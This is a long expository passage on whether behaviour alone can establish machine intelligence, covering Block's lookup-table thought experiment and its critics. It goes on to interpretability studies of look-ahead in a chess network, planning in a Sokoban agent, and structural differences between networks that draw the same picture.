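Because AIQ is measured as a volume, it can also be much lower than the average of a system's test scores. A system that scores half marks in both of the original tests gets a quarter of the maximum AIQ, and one that scores half marks in ten unrelated tests would get about a thousandth. A chess program that plays perfectly but scores zero on language gets an AIQ of zero, the same as a program that can do nothing.

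## Why identical behaviour may not settle the matter

Even a well-designed behavioural test covers only a sample of what a system can do, but testing every possible input might still not show whether the system is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could respond identically to every possible input, and so get the same result on every behavioural test, even though one was intelligent and the other was not. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason at all, rather than cleverer than someone else.

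### A machine with every reply stored

Block first looked for the strongest definition of intelligence that mentions only behaviour. Passing the Turing test is a poor candidate, because the result depends on the interrogator's judgement. He therefore supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone had found an exact definition of a "sensible" reply. He also defined intelligence by what a system can do rather than what it tends to do, since an intelligent person may be paralysed or may pretend to be stupid. Intelligence then becomes the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The usual objection to defining pain by behaviour is that someone could fake it. This objection seems to fail for intelligence, because anything that could fake intelligence perfectly would apparently have to be intelligent.

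Block designed his machine, which he thought had "the intelligence of a toaster", as an exception. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. The programmers list everything the interrogator might type first and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the interrogator might type next, reply to that, and continue until the hour is full. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine what one particular person would say. In *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995), that person is Block's Aunt Bubbles, who answers "Explain general relativity" with "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

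The argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has this capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up every reply in a finite table could have this capacity for conversations of any fixed length.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. Intelligence is therefore more than this capacity, and depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

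In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli", as Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the usual meaning of the word. Block kept this central idea, but used the machine to refute a more careful definition and answered a long list of objections.

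His conclusion allows an intelligent machine to work differently from a human brain. If friendly Martians processed information very differently from people, he would still call them intelligent. He rules out only one way of producing behaviour, which is very simple processing of an enormous memory. He says the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but admits he cannot say much about what this richness is.

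The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. Block imagines Martian eyes that work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list these sequences too, and store a movement for a robot to make after each one.

Some objections concern the details of the test. A table written last year could not answer questions about this week's news, but neither could someone who had spent 25 years on a desert island, and that person could still be intelligent. A tester could also keep the length of the conversation secret, so that the programmers would not know how large to make the table. Block replies that people have limits too, since hardly anyone could keep up a conversation for ninety years. A critic might answer that people could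 go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. But this answer separates the ability to think from memory and motivation, which is already a claim about how people work inside.

### How large the table would be

Suppose each of the interrogator's turns is 20 words long and the vocabulary is 10,000 words. There are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible turns. Most are gibberish, so suppose instead that on average only 100 words could sensibly come next at each point. That leaves 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible turns. Ten such turns give (10⁴⁰)¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible histories, each of which needs its own reply.

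The machine's own turns do not increase the number of entries, because the table stores only one reply to each history. Histories of fewer than ten turns add only about one part in 10⁴⁰. The calculation leaves out turns of other lengths, spelling mistakes and deliberate nonsense. A real interrogator could type any of these, so including them would make the table larger. The least certain assumption is the figure of 100 words. If it were 10, the table would have 10²⁰⁰ entries.

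Block made his own estimate, starting from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long test contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing only one reply per history would reduce this to about 10⁷⁵⁰, because only the interrogator's 50 sentences would then vary.

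He also suggested ways to save space, such as limiting the test to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words. In the example of ten turns, if one word in a hundred still makes sense as the next word, the average number of choices falls from 100 to 8.5. The table then needs 8.5²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁸⁶, which is far fewer than before but still far too many to build.

### What a machine could really store

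The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that passing a Turing test is still excellent evidence of intelligence in any machine that could physically exist.

The argument has two steps. The first goes from the questions an interrogator asked to those they could have asked. For this step, Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose someone claims that two complicated networks of dots and lines are different, not one network drawn twice. A sceptic secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots rearranged, and asks which one it was. If the networks are the same, the claimant can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers still give the sceptic no proof in the strict sense, but the sceptic can make the remaining doubt as small as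 they like by repeating the test.

Someone who throws darts at random at a board and hits a red area three times in four can infer that roughly three-quarters of the board is red. Shieber treats possible conversations as the board and sensible performances as the red area. Suppose he counts a machine as having a general capacity if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. If a machine without that capacity takes k randomly chosen tests, the probability that it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them is at most e^(−k/16). This upper limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 tests.

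The second step is to ask how a machine could have such a capacity. A machine that stored only the conversations in the test would need little memory but would fail almost all the others. To cover even half of them by storage, it would need a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber therefore estimates how much information the universe could hold. If every cell of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across held one bit, the total would be under 10²⁰⁰ bits. A more careful physical estimate is about 10¹²⁰ bits. The table in the earlier example, with just one bit for each reply, would fill 10²⁸⁰ universes of that capacity.

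A table of 10²⁰⁰ bits, a generous estimate of the universe's capacity, could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible histories. Written English contains about five bits of information per word, so the table would run out after about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would still be only about 800 words, or four minutes. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also takes account of the time needed for communication. His later summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds.

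The calculation assumes that the tester chooses conversations at random from all possible ones. Real interrogators don't do this. Those in Jones and Bergen's study mostly made small talk, which is easier to prepare for. Shieber warns that an interrogator can make a weak program look impressive by staying on subjects it handles well. He also acknowledges that the result rules out the complete table but not every unintelligent machine. Block had mentioned a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like ELIZA's, such as turning a person's own words into questions. He thought it might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and stop paying attention. A machine like that could fit in the universe, so a tester has to catch it by asking good questions.

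### Adding numbers from a book

Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), makes a similar point with a task that is easier to analyse than conversation. He mainly argues against John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a book's instructions. Levesque replies that whether the person would learn Chinese by memorising the book depends on what is in it.

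Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to hand back each total. Book A contains the answer to every possible list. Someone using it would only be looking up totals, but it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. A partial version would be useless. Levesque thinks 10²⁰ answers is about the most anyone could store today, so the chance of finding a randomly chosen list among them would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

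Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10-by-10 table of the sums of single digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying digits. It never mentions addition. Levesque argues that a person who memorised Book B would still know how to add, because they would be doing much the same as schoolchildren do.

Book B also contains a small lookup table, so the use of stored answers can't be what distinguishes it from Book A. Levesque also considers Book C, which relies on a stored table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. He counts this as adding too, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. For him, the important difference is that Books B and C break the problem into parts and combine the results, which makes them easy to adapt to longer lists. Going from twenty numbers to twenty-one would multiply Book A's entries by ten billion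 but add at most a page to Book B.

He concludes that if nobody can fake the addition of twenty numbers, it is absurd to suppose that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation. This is plausible for lookup tables, but the comparison is less helpful for other methods. Almost any procedure that reliably gets totals by taking the numbers apart counts as adding, but Block and his critics disagree about whether every procedure that produces sensible conversation counts as thinking.

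### Block's answer to the problem of size

Block anticipated the objection that the table could not exist. His main answer is that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking a definition, and a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. He later compared unintelligent machines that pass the Turing test to married bachelors. If "intelligent" means able to pass the test, no such machine could exist, even in a universe with different laws of physics.

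Block also tried to show that the machine's table might be physically possible. He suggested that if some matter were infinitely divisible, a space the size of a head could hold unlimited information. Shieber replies that the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits applies however finely matter divides. By 1995, Block was describing the machine as logically but not physically possible.

So Block's argument still works against someone who uses behaviour to define intelligence, but it gives a tester little reason to worry that a real machine contains such a table. Someone who wants to keep the definition could add a condition that excludes such tables. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed, roughly, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that adding this condition concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the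 machine.

Block also thought the condition would not exclude every unintelligent machine. He imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body. It would not need an enormous table, and an hour of conversation would require the same apparatus as a minute. He thought it was arguably not intelligent, since it would only be calculating how particles move. He extended the claim to a machine that simulates a person's psychological mechanisms. This is much harder to accept, because such a machine would reproduce the organisation of the person's thinking as well as its results. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that this last claim went too far.

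Shieber accepts a condition like Dennett's and argues that testers can check from the outside whether a machine meets it, because no machine small enough to exist could pass by looking up its answers in a table. He does not try to show that the condition concerns only behaviour.

### The table together with its maker

Another objection is that the table seems stupid only because Block wrongly leaves the people who wrote it out of the system. They had to think of all its replies, and the table and those people together are intelligent.

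Block agrees that any intelligence in the replies is the programmers'. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them came up with it for that exact conversation. But he denies that every machine's intelligence belongs to its designers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it would work out its own replies, and its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's does not belong to its parents. The distinction matters for dividing credit between a product and its maker, but it does not answer the objection to the definition, because the table passes the test by itself, perhaps long after its writers have died. A two-way radio, by contrast, can give sensible replies only while an intelligent person is listening at the other end.

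Block also says that the table would be no more intelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. It would then have no maker to include in the system, so anyone who attributes the table's lack of intelligence to its origin needs a different explanation for the accidental one. Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence in both cases because its processing is too simple.

How the programmers fill the table may still affect what the example shows. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argues that the example should not allow conscious beings to produce the table by acting out the replies to all possible inputs. Such a table would be a recording of an immense amount of actual thought, and people might decide whether the recording is intelligent based on how it was made. Block's accidental table avoids this problem but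 is an even stranger case to judge.

### Accepting that the table is intelligent

The most direct reply is to reject the third premise. Legg and Hutter do this when they give full credit to a large enough table of stored answers. Shieber explains the attraction of this view by comparing intelligence with fluency in Italian. A child can pretend to have a cold by coughing and complaining, because a cold is a hidden cause of the symptoms. But if someone has talked in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say that they are only pretending to be fluent. People who think intelligence is like fluency would therefore count the table as intelligent.

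Block answers with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is sure of either two draws or a win and a loss. People who discover the trick stop thinking he is a genius. Block concludes that he is using "intelligent" in its ordinary sense when he denies that the table is intelligent, because a performance that merely reflects someone else's intelligence is no evidence of the performer's own.

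The story of Jones does not fully support Block's argument. Jones does not behave like a grandmaster in every possible situation, because he could not play as well against a single opponent. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each interrogator's messages to the other, but a test with only one interrogator would expose it. These cases show that a performance can mislead people who have seen only part of what a system does. In Block's thought experiment, by contrast, no further test within the hour would expose the machine.

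Another objection is that people might turn out to work like the table. Block finds this incredible, but says that if it were true, he might have to admit that the table was intelligent. He compares this to an atheist's admission that if he were God, God would exist. That is a fair answer, but it makes his view depend partly on how human thought works.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is not intelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, a behaviourist can deny that the machine is intelligent without looking inside it. Block's robot is a harder case for this view, because the programmers can store movements as well as words, and so can copy whatever a person would do in response to sights and sounds.

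None of this forces anyone to accept the third premise. People's experience of looking things up comes from dictionaries and telephone books. A machine with 10⁴⁰⁰ stored replies is so unlike these that the intuition that it isn't thinking deserves less confidence than an intuition about Jones. But anyone who defends the table as intelligent has to accept that a machine can be intelligent even if all it ever does is find a matching entry and print what comes next.

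### Structure as definition and structure as evidence

One reason to care about a system's structure is that structure may be part of what intelligence is, so that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation yet differ in intelligence. Block tried to prove this, but his proof works only for people who share his intuition that a machine answering from a lookup table is not intelligent.

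The other reason, which Ngo gave in the dispute over goals, is that structure is evidence about behaviour nobody has seen yet. Suppose a program solves all 1,000 puzzles in a published collection, each asking for a forced checkmate in three moves. The program either has stored the solutions or searches every line of play to the required depth, which always finds the mate. Before reading the code, a tester thinks these explanations equally likely, and the perfect score does not favour either because both predict it. On new puzzles of the same kind, the search would solve all of them and the stored solutions none, so the tester gives the program a 50 per cent chance of solving any new puzzle. Reading the code changes that estimate to 100 or 0 per cent.

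This conclusion doesn't depend on any view about whether tables can think. Legg and Hutter could accept it, because a program that fails on new puzzles also scores lower by their definition. It would apply even to Block's machine. The machine might match another system word for word for an hour, but someone who knew it was an hour-long table would know that it could not reply in the sixty-first minute. Block draws a related distinction between performance, which is what a system does, and competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. He regards performance as evidence for competence.

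A system's internal structure is useful evidence only while some of its behaviour is unknown. If testers were certain that two systems would always behave identically, only Block's intuition would distinguish them, but testers never have that certainty. They can often try new puzzles instead of examining the code. This is a small-scale version of Shieber's argument, which infers structure from behaviour.

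Structural evidence is more valuable to people who did not run the test. Shieber points out that a transcript of a successful Turing test should not convince a third party, who cannot know whether the interrogator chose the questions freely or kept to ones the program could answer. Even someone watching the conversation could not tell. A log showing whether each reply came from a stored list would help an outsider judge how the program would do with other questions.

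## Testing intelligence by looking inside the system

Testers can identify an unintelligent system from a log showing that its replies come from a stored list, but they have more difficulty specifying which internal features would indicate intelligence. Candidates include search, an internal model of the world, and representations that a system can reuse for new purposes. A tester who relies on one of these has to establish that the system has the feature, that it uses the feature, and that the feature is evidence of intelligence.

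### Performance and intelligence as separate measurements

In 2000, engineers preparing a workshop for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted to measure the intelligence of machines such as unmanned vehicles. Their NIST paper, *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, distinguished a "vector of performance" from a "vector of intelligence" (a vector is a list of numbers). The vector of performance records the outputs a buyer cares about, such as the temperature and humidity of each room an air-conditioning system serves. The tester compares these outputs with the specification.

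The vector of intelligence mostly describes how the system works. The white paper gives an example with 25 entries, including how far back the system's memory reaches, how many objects it can store, how far ahead it plans, and at how many levels of detail it represents the world. For our chess program, the vector of performance might contain the share of games won, and the vector of intelligence might contain the depth of the search.

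A tester can't just add up the entries, because a higher number is not always better. The white paper warns that a system with too many associations between stored objects may solve problems more slowly. It also describes a clever controller that does worse than a simple one at keeping a room at a set temperature, because it starts adjusting the humidity and looking for patterns in the user's commands.

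The engineers wanted structural measurements partly because they thought a system could win a competition by pretending to be intelligent. But they saw that a structural measurement needs a justification. A building code sets a minimum beam thickness because buildings with thin beams may collapse, and the white paper aimed to trace the structural requirements for intelligence back to success in the same way. It offered its 25 entries only as an example, without evidence comparable to the engineering knowledge behind a building code. One of its questions for the workshop was what it would mean for two systems to perform the same but differ in intelligence, and whether the difference was worth any money.

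### Finding a feature and showing that it matters

A tester can read the search depth of a handwritten chess program from its code. A neural network has no line of code labelled "search". It consists of layers of simple units, and for each input the units produce numbers called activations, which depend on the weights set by training. A structural test of a network usually goes as follows:

1. Name the feature, and work out what the activations should contain if the network has it.
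2. Look for this information, often with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations.
3. Change the activations that seem to carry the feature.
4. Check whether the network's behaviour changes in the way the feature predicts, and whether similar changes elsewhere have a smaller effect.

A successful probe shows only that someone can extract the information from the activations, and the probe itself may have done most of the computation needed to get it. For example, a chess network's early activations contain the whole position, so a probe powerful enough to play chess could calculate the best continuation from them even if the network chose its moves at random. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

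The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. To find out whether the network depends on a piece of information, researchers have to remove it and check whether the network's behavior changes.

Interventions can also mislead. Damaging almost any part of an engine may stop the car, and large changes to a network's activations may ruin its output for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested. The evidence is stronger when a small change has the specific effect the tester predicted and control changes of the same size do not.

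### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the search program. This network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. Its developers trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, but nobody wrote a search into the network itself.

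The network has 15 layers, with separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

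The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and kept the remaining puzzles that Leela solved, about 22,500. For each, they made a slightly different position, for instance by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network was hardly affected. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

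The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. Replacing the activations for the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50 per cent into 37 per cent.

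They also found how some of this information travels. One attention head in layer 12, a component that passes information between squares, often passed it from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. A single number controls this flow in each puzzle. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such numbers. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

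Finally, a simple probe identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. On its own, this result would have shown only that the network contained the information.

The evidence that Leela uses future moves is strong for these puzzles, but they are not typical positions. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network solved, and in 83 per cent of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their work and found evidence that the network considers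 several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly between positions.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. It was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a separate model for predicting the results of its moves. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more levels when given extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

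Bush and colleagues first defined a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They then trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw picture of the board. Together, their predictions for all the squares often formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

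The researchers watched these paths develop. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some examples, the agent seemed to start with a direct route for a box, then replace it with a longer one when the direct route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan predicted its eventual actions more accurately.

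To test whether the plans affected the agent's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. For squares on the short route, they shifted the agent's activations in the direction that the probe associated with "the agent will never step here." For the first square of the long route, they used the direction associated with the agent stepping onto it. They did the same in levels where a box could be moved along a short or a long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with directions from untrained probes.

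| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, changes in arbitrary directions also sent the agent the long way round about 30 per cent of the time, so the 56 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is less impressive than it looks. The results for the agent's own route are much clearer. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and in their examples the decoded plan changed to follow the rest.

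The experiment supports some parts of their definition better than others. The probes show that the agent represents its future moves, and the interventions show that these representations guide its behavior. The evidence that it evaluates its plans comes mainly from individual examples in which a better plan replaced a poor one. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. A process that extended and corrected paths by fixed local rules might produce similar examples.

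### Whether training favours search

Two game-playing networks are not enough evidence that training generally produces search, but the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave a reason to expect that it would. The instruction "look for the action that best achieves the goal" is much shorter than a list of responses to every situation, so if training favours compact solutions, it should favour search.

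Ivan Vendrov disputed this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. Vendrov pointed out that a short program can take a very long time to run. For example, the shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order. A neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each input, so any computation it uses for search can't be used to improve a direct response. He also thought that gradient descent favours numerically small weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. He expected it to produce something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, except in tasks such as random mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

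John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that many people think of search too narrowly, as generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones. Someone who wants to fit in a trip to the supermarket instead looks for a gap in their calendar first, because time is the tightest constraint, and only then chooses a shop near where they will be. Wentworth defined general-purpose search as any process that accepts a wide range of problems and returns a plan that solves the one it receives.

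He gave two reasons why such a process could be efficient enough for training to find it. First, a system can generate its own heuristics by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and the length of that line helps it choose which passages to explore. Second, a search can run smaller searches of the same kind. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a system can look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. One procedure that accepts any start and destination can do all of this, so a network doesn't need a separate one for each journey.

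Vendrov wrote in a comment that these arguments had made him much more inclined to expect search. He still rejected the claim that training favours compact descriptions. He argued that if it did, people should be able to shrink a large language model to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but the model gets much worse after shrinking by about half. He also thought that the argument from self-calling search applied only to recurrent networks, which feed the results of their computation back into themselves. Most language models are transformers, which he did not count as recurrent.

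Part of the disagreement is over the word "search". For Vendrov, the more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is, so a person who solves a problem by analogy and considers only a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching. Wentworth would call this search if the same method worked for many problems. When a reader objected that this definition seemed to include lookup tables, Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

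The experiments give each side some support. In 2022 Vendrov said, with some uncertainty, that he did not expect the move-proposing network of the chess program AlphaZero to be searching. Leela's design is based on AlphaZero, and the evidence that Leela looks ahead along several lines counts against his view, though Leela's developers had trained it to imitate a search. The Sokoban agent is recurrent and plays a game in which shortcuts often fail, so it fits the exceptions Vendrov allowed. Neither experiment shows general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. To show that, a tester would have to give the network a new goal, such as losing at chess, and find that the same internal process now worked towards it.

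Other trained networks seem to rely on heuristics. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples, including a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. One of its rules applied only if a player had just moved to one particular square and two others were occupied. The paper also cites evidence that language models often do arithmetic with many overlapping rules, each for a limited range of numbers, instead of one general method.

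### Why search should count for more

Finding search in one system and heuristics in another does not settle which is more intelligent. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a maze-solving program that might search the passages systematically or just use good heuristics. If it reaches the exit either way, a tester needs a reason to give more credit for the search. The natural reason, that search is closer to thinking, relies on a theory of intelligence that nobody has.

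The NIST engineers' comparison with building codes suggests a better reason to look inside a system. Suppose a tester collects 40 chess programs that each solve 80 per cent of a published set of puzzles, and finds that 20 of them search while the other 20 use heuristics. The tester then gives them all puzzles on a board with an extra column. If the searching programs solve 70 per cent on average and the others 40, the tester has reason to give search some weight. Looking inside a similar program that solves 80 per cent of the published puzzles will then help to predict how it would do on the wider board. If both groups average 55 per cent, this test provides no reason to give search any weight, however much it resembles thinking.

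Vendrov suspected that systems that search are more brittle than equally capable ones that don't, and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. Wentworth thought a system might suddenly become much more capable if it acquired general-purpose search. They disagree about how search would affect a system outside its training conditions, and more detailed pictures of activations won't settle this without tests of how systems behave there.

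Even a feature that a network demonstrably uses may predict its answers poorly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the Leela network would choose if its computation ended after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. In 45.6 per cent of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

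Leela still looked ahead in these positions, even though it got the puzzles wrong. A probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles that Leela solved. Interfering with the same attention head as before still made the winning move less likely. A tester with only this evidence would have wrongly concluded that Leela was solving these puzzles by looking ahead.

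Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solution, because 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. They changed the activations near the end of the network to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, and random changes had much less effect. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the changed network also solved about a third of the general puzzles for which no layer had previously found the answer. The change must therefore do more than restore forgotten solutions.

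Leela still plays better overall with its late layers than without them. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was about 600 points higher than the rating of the version without the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues think that a preference for safety is sensible in the games on which Leela trained and harmful mainly in unusual positions. How much weight a structural feature deserves therefore depends on the tasks used to test the system. Someone who tests only with puzzles that need a sacrifice will value look-ahead more, and caution less, than someone who tests with whole games.

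Structural tests thus depend on behavioural ones for validation, but they are not redundant. Once testers have established that a feature predicts success, they can use it to judge systems on tasks that are too expensive or dangerous to try, or to question a surprising test score, much as people used thermoscopes to correct bodily sensation. The Sokoban study gives a small example of how to establish such a connection. Bush and colleagues examined 50 versions of their agent saved during early training and found that those with more accurate plans gained more from extra time before moving. But a connection found within one agent, or among chess programs, may not hold for a language model.

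This also suggests an answer to the NIST engineers' question about money. A buyer has no reason to pay more for the system that plans further ahead if both systems perform equally well in every situation where the buyer will use them. If the buyer expects new situations, planning further ahead is worth as much as the better performance it predicts.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Some researchers think that a system's structure matters even when its behaviour is perfect. Kumar and colleagues tested this with very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the position of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every possible input. The setup resembles Block's pair of systems that behave identically, but it is small enough to build.

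One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose parents from a set of 15 pictures, and the site produced the next generation by randomly changing the networks behind the chosen ones. Over many generations, one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into a standard layered form and gave a copy random weights. They then trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the picture it produced was effectively identical to the original.

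The researchers then plotted each unit's activation at every pixel. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained copy showed no symmetry until its last layer. Kumar and colleagues call its representation "fractured", because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and "entangled", because parts that should be independent affect each other.

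Kumar and colleagues also changed weights one at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some changes opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and most left it recognisable. In the trained copy, the changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers chose which examples to show, but published the full set so that readers could check whether the examples were typical.

The difference may come from how Picbreeder's networks were selected. Users chose among randomly altered networks, so a network that still produced recognizable pictures when altered was more likely to have descendants. The copy was trained only to match one finished picture, so it was not rewarded for this ability. Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent in general, and think that training towards a single fixed goal may matter more.

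Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large language models have fractured representations, but the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly three times out of three, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This is a behavioural result from an old model, with very few trials. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, but they acknowledge that its developers might have fixed this either by giving it a single method of adding or by covering more cases.

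### Whether some features matter in themselves

Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy an "imposter" because it looks right on the outside but is "not the real thing underneath the hood". This sounds like a claim that good structure matters for its own sake, much like Block's view of his lookup machine. If that is right, a structural test only needs to find the right kind of processing and doesn't need to predict anything. Someone might similarly care whether a friend's honesty comes from valuing the truth or from never having had a good opportunity to lie.

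But Kumar and colleagues explain why the skull's representation matters by appealing to what a system could do next. A network that represents symmetry once can produce new faces through small changes, and should learn them more easily. These are predictions about the network's behaviour after further training, and changing weights one at a time gives only indirect evidence for them. A more direct test would train both networks to draw a second face and compare how many examples each needed. If the trained copy learned just as quickly, it would be harder to say what was wrong with it.

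Defenders of the stronger claim could compare intelligence to gold. People first recognised gold by its colour and weight, but chemists now identify it by the number of protons in its atoms. A metal that passed every jeweller's test for gold would still not be gold if its atoms had a different number of protons. Perhaps search, or something else inside a system, underlies intelligent behaviour as the number of protons underlies the colour of gold.

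The comparison shows that a structural definition can be reasonable, but that it needs a theory to support it. Chemists define gold by its number of protons because they have a theory that connects that number with gold's other properties and explains why some metals resemble it. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and assessments of a system can differ depending on which feature is treated as essential. A tester who chose search would give credit to a chess program that relies on brute force, while one who chose reusable representations might rank the same program very low.

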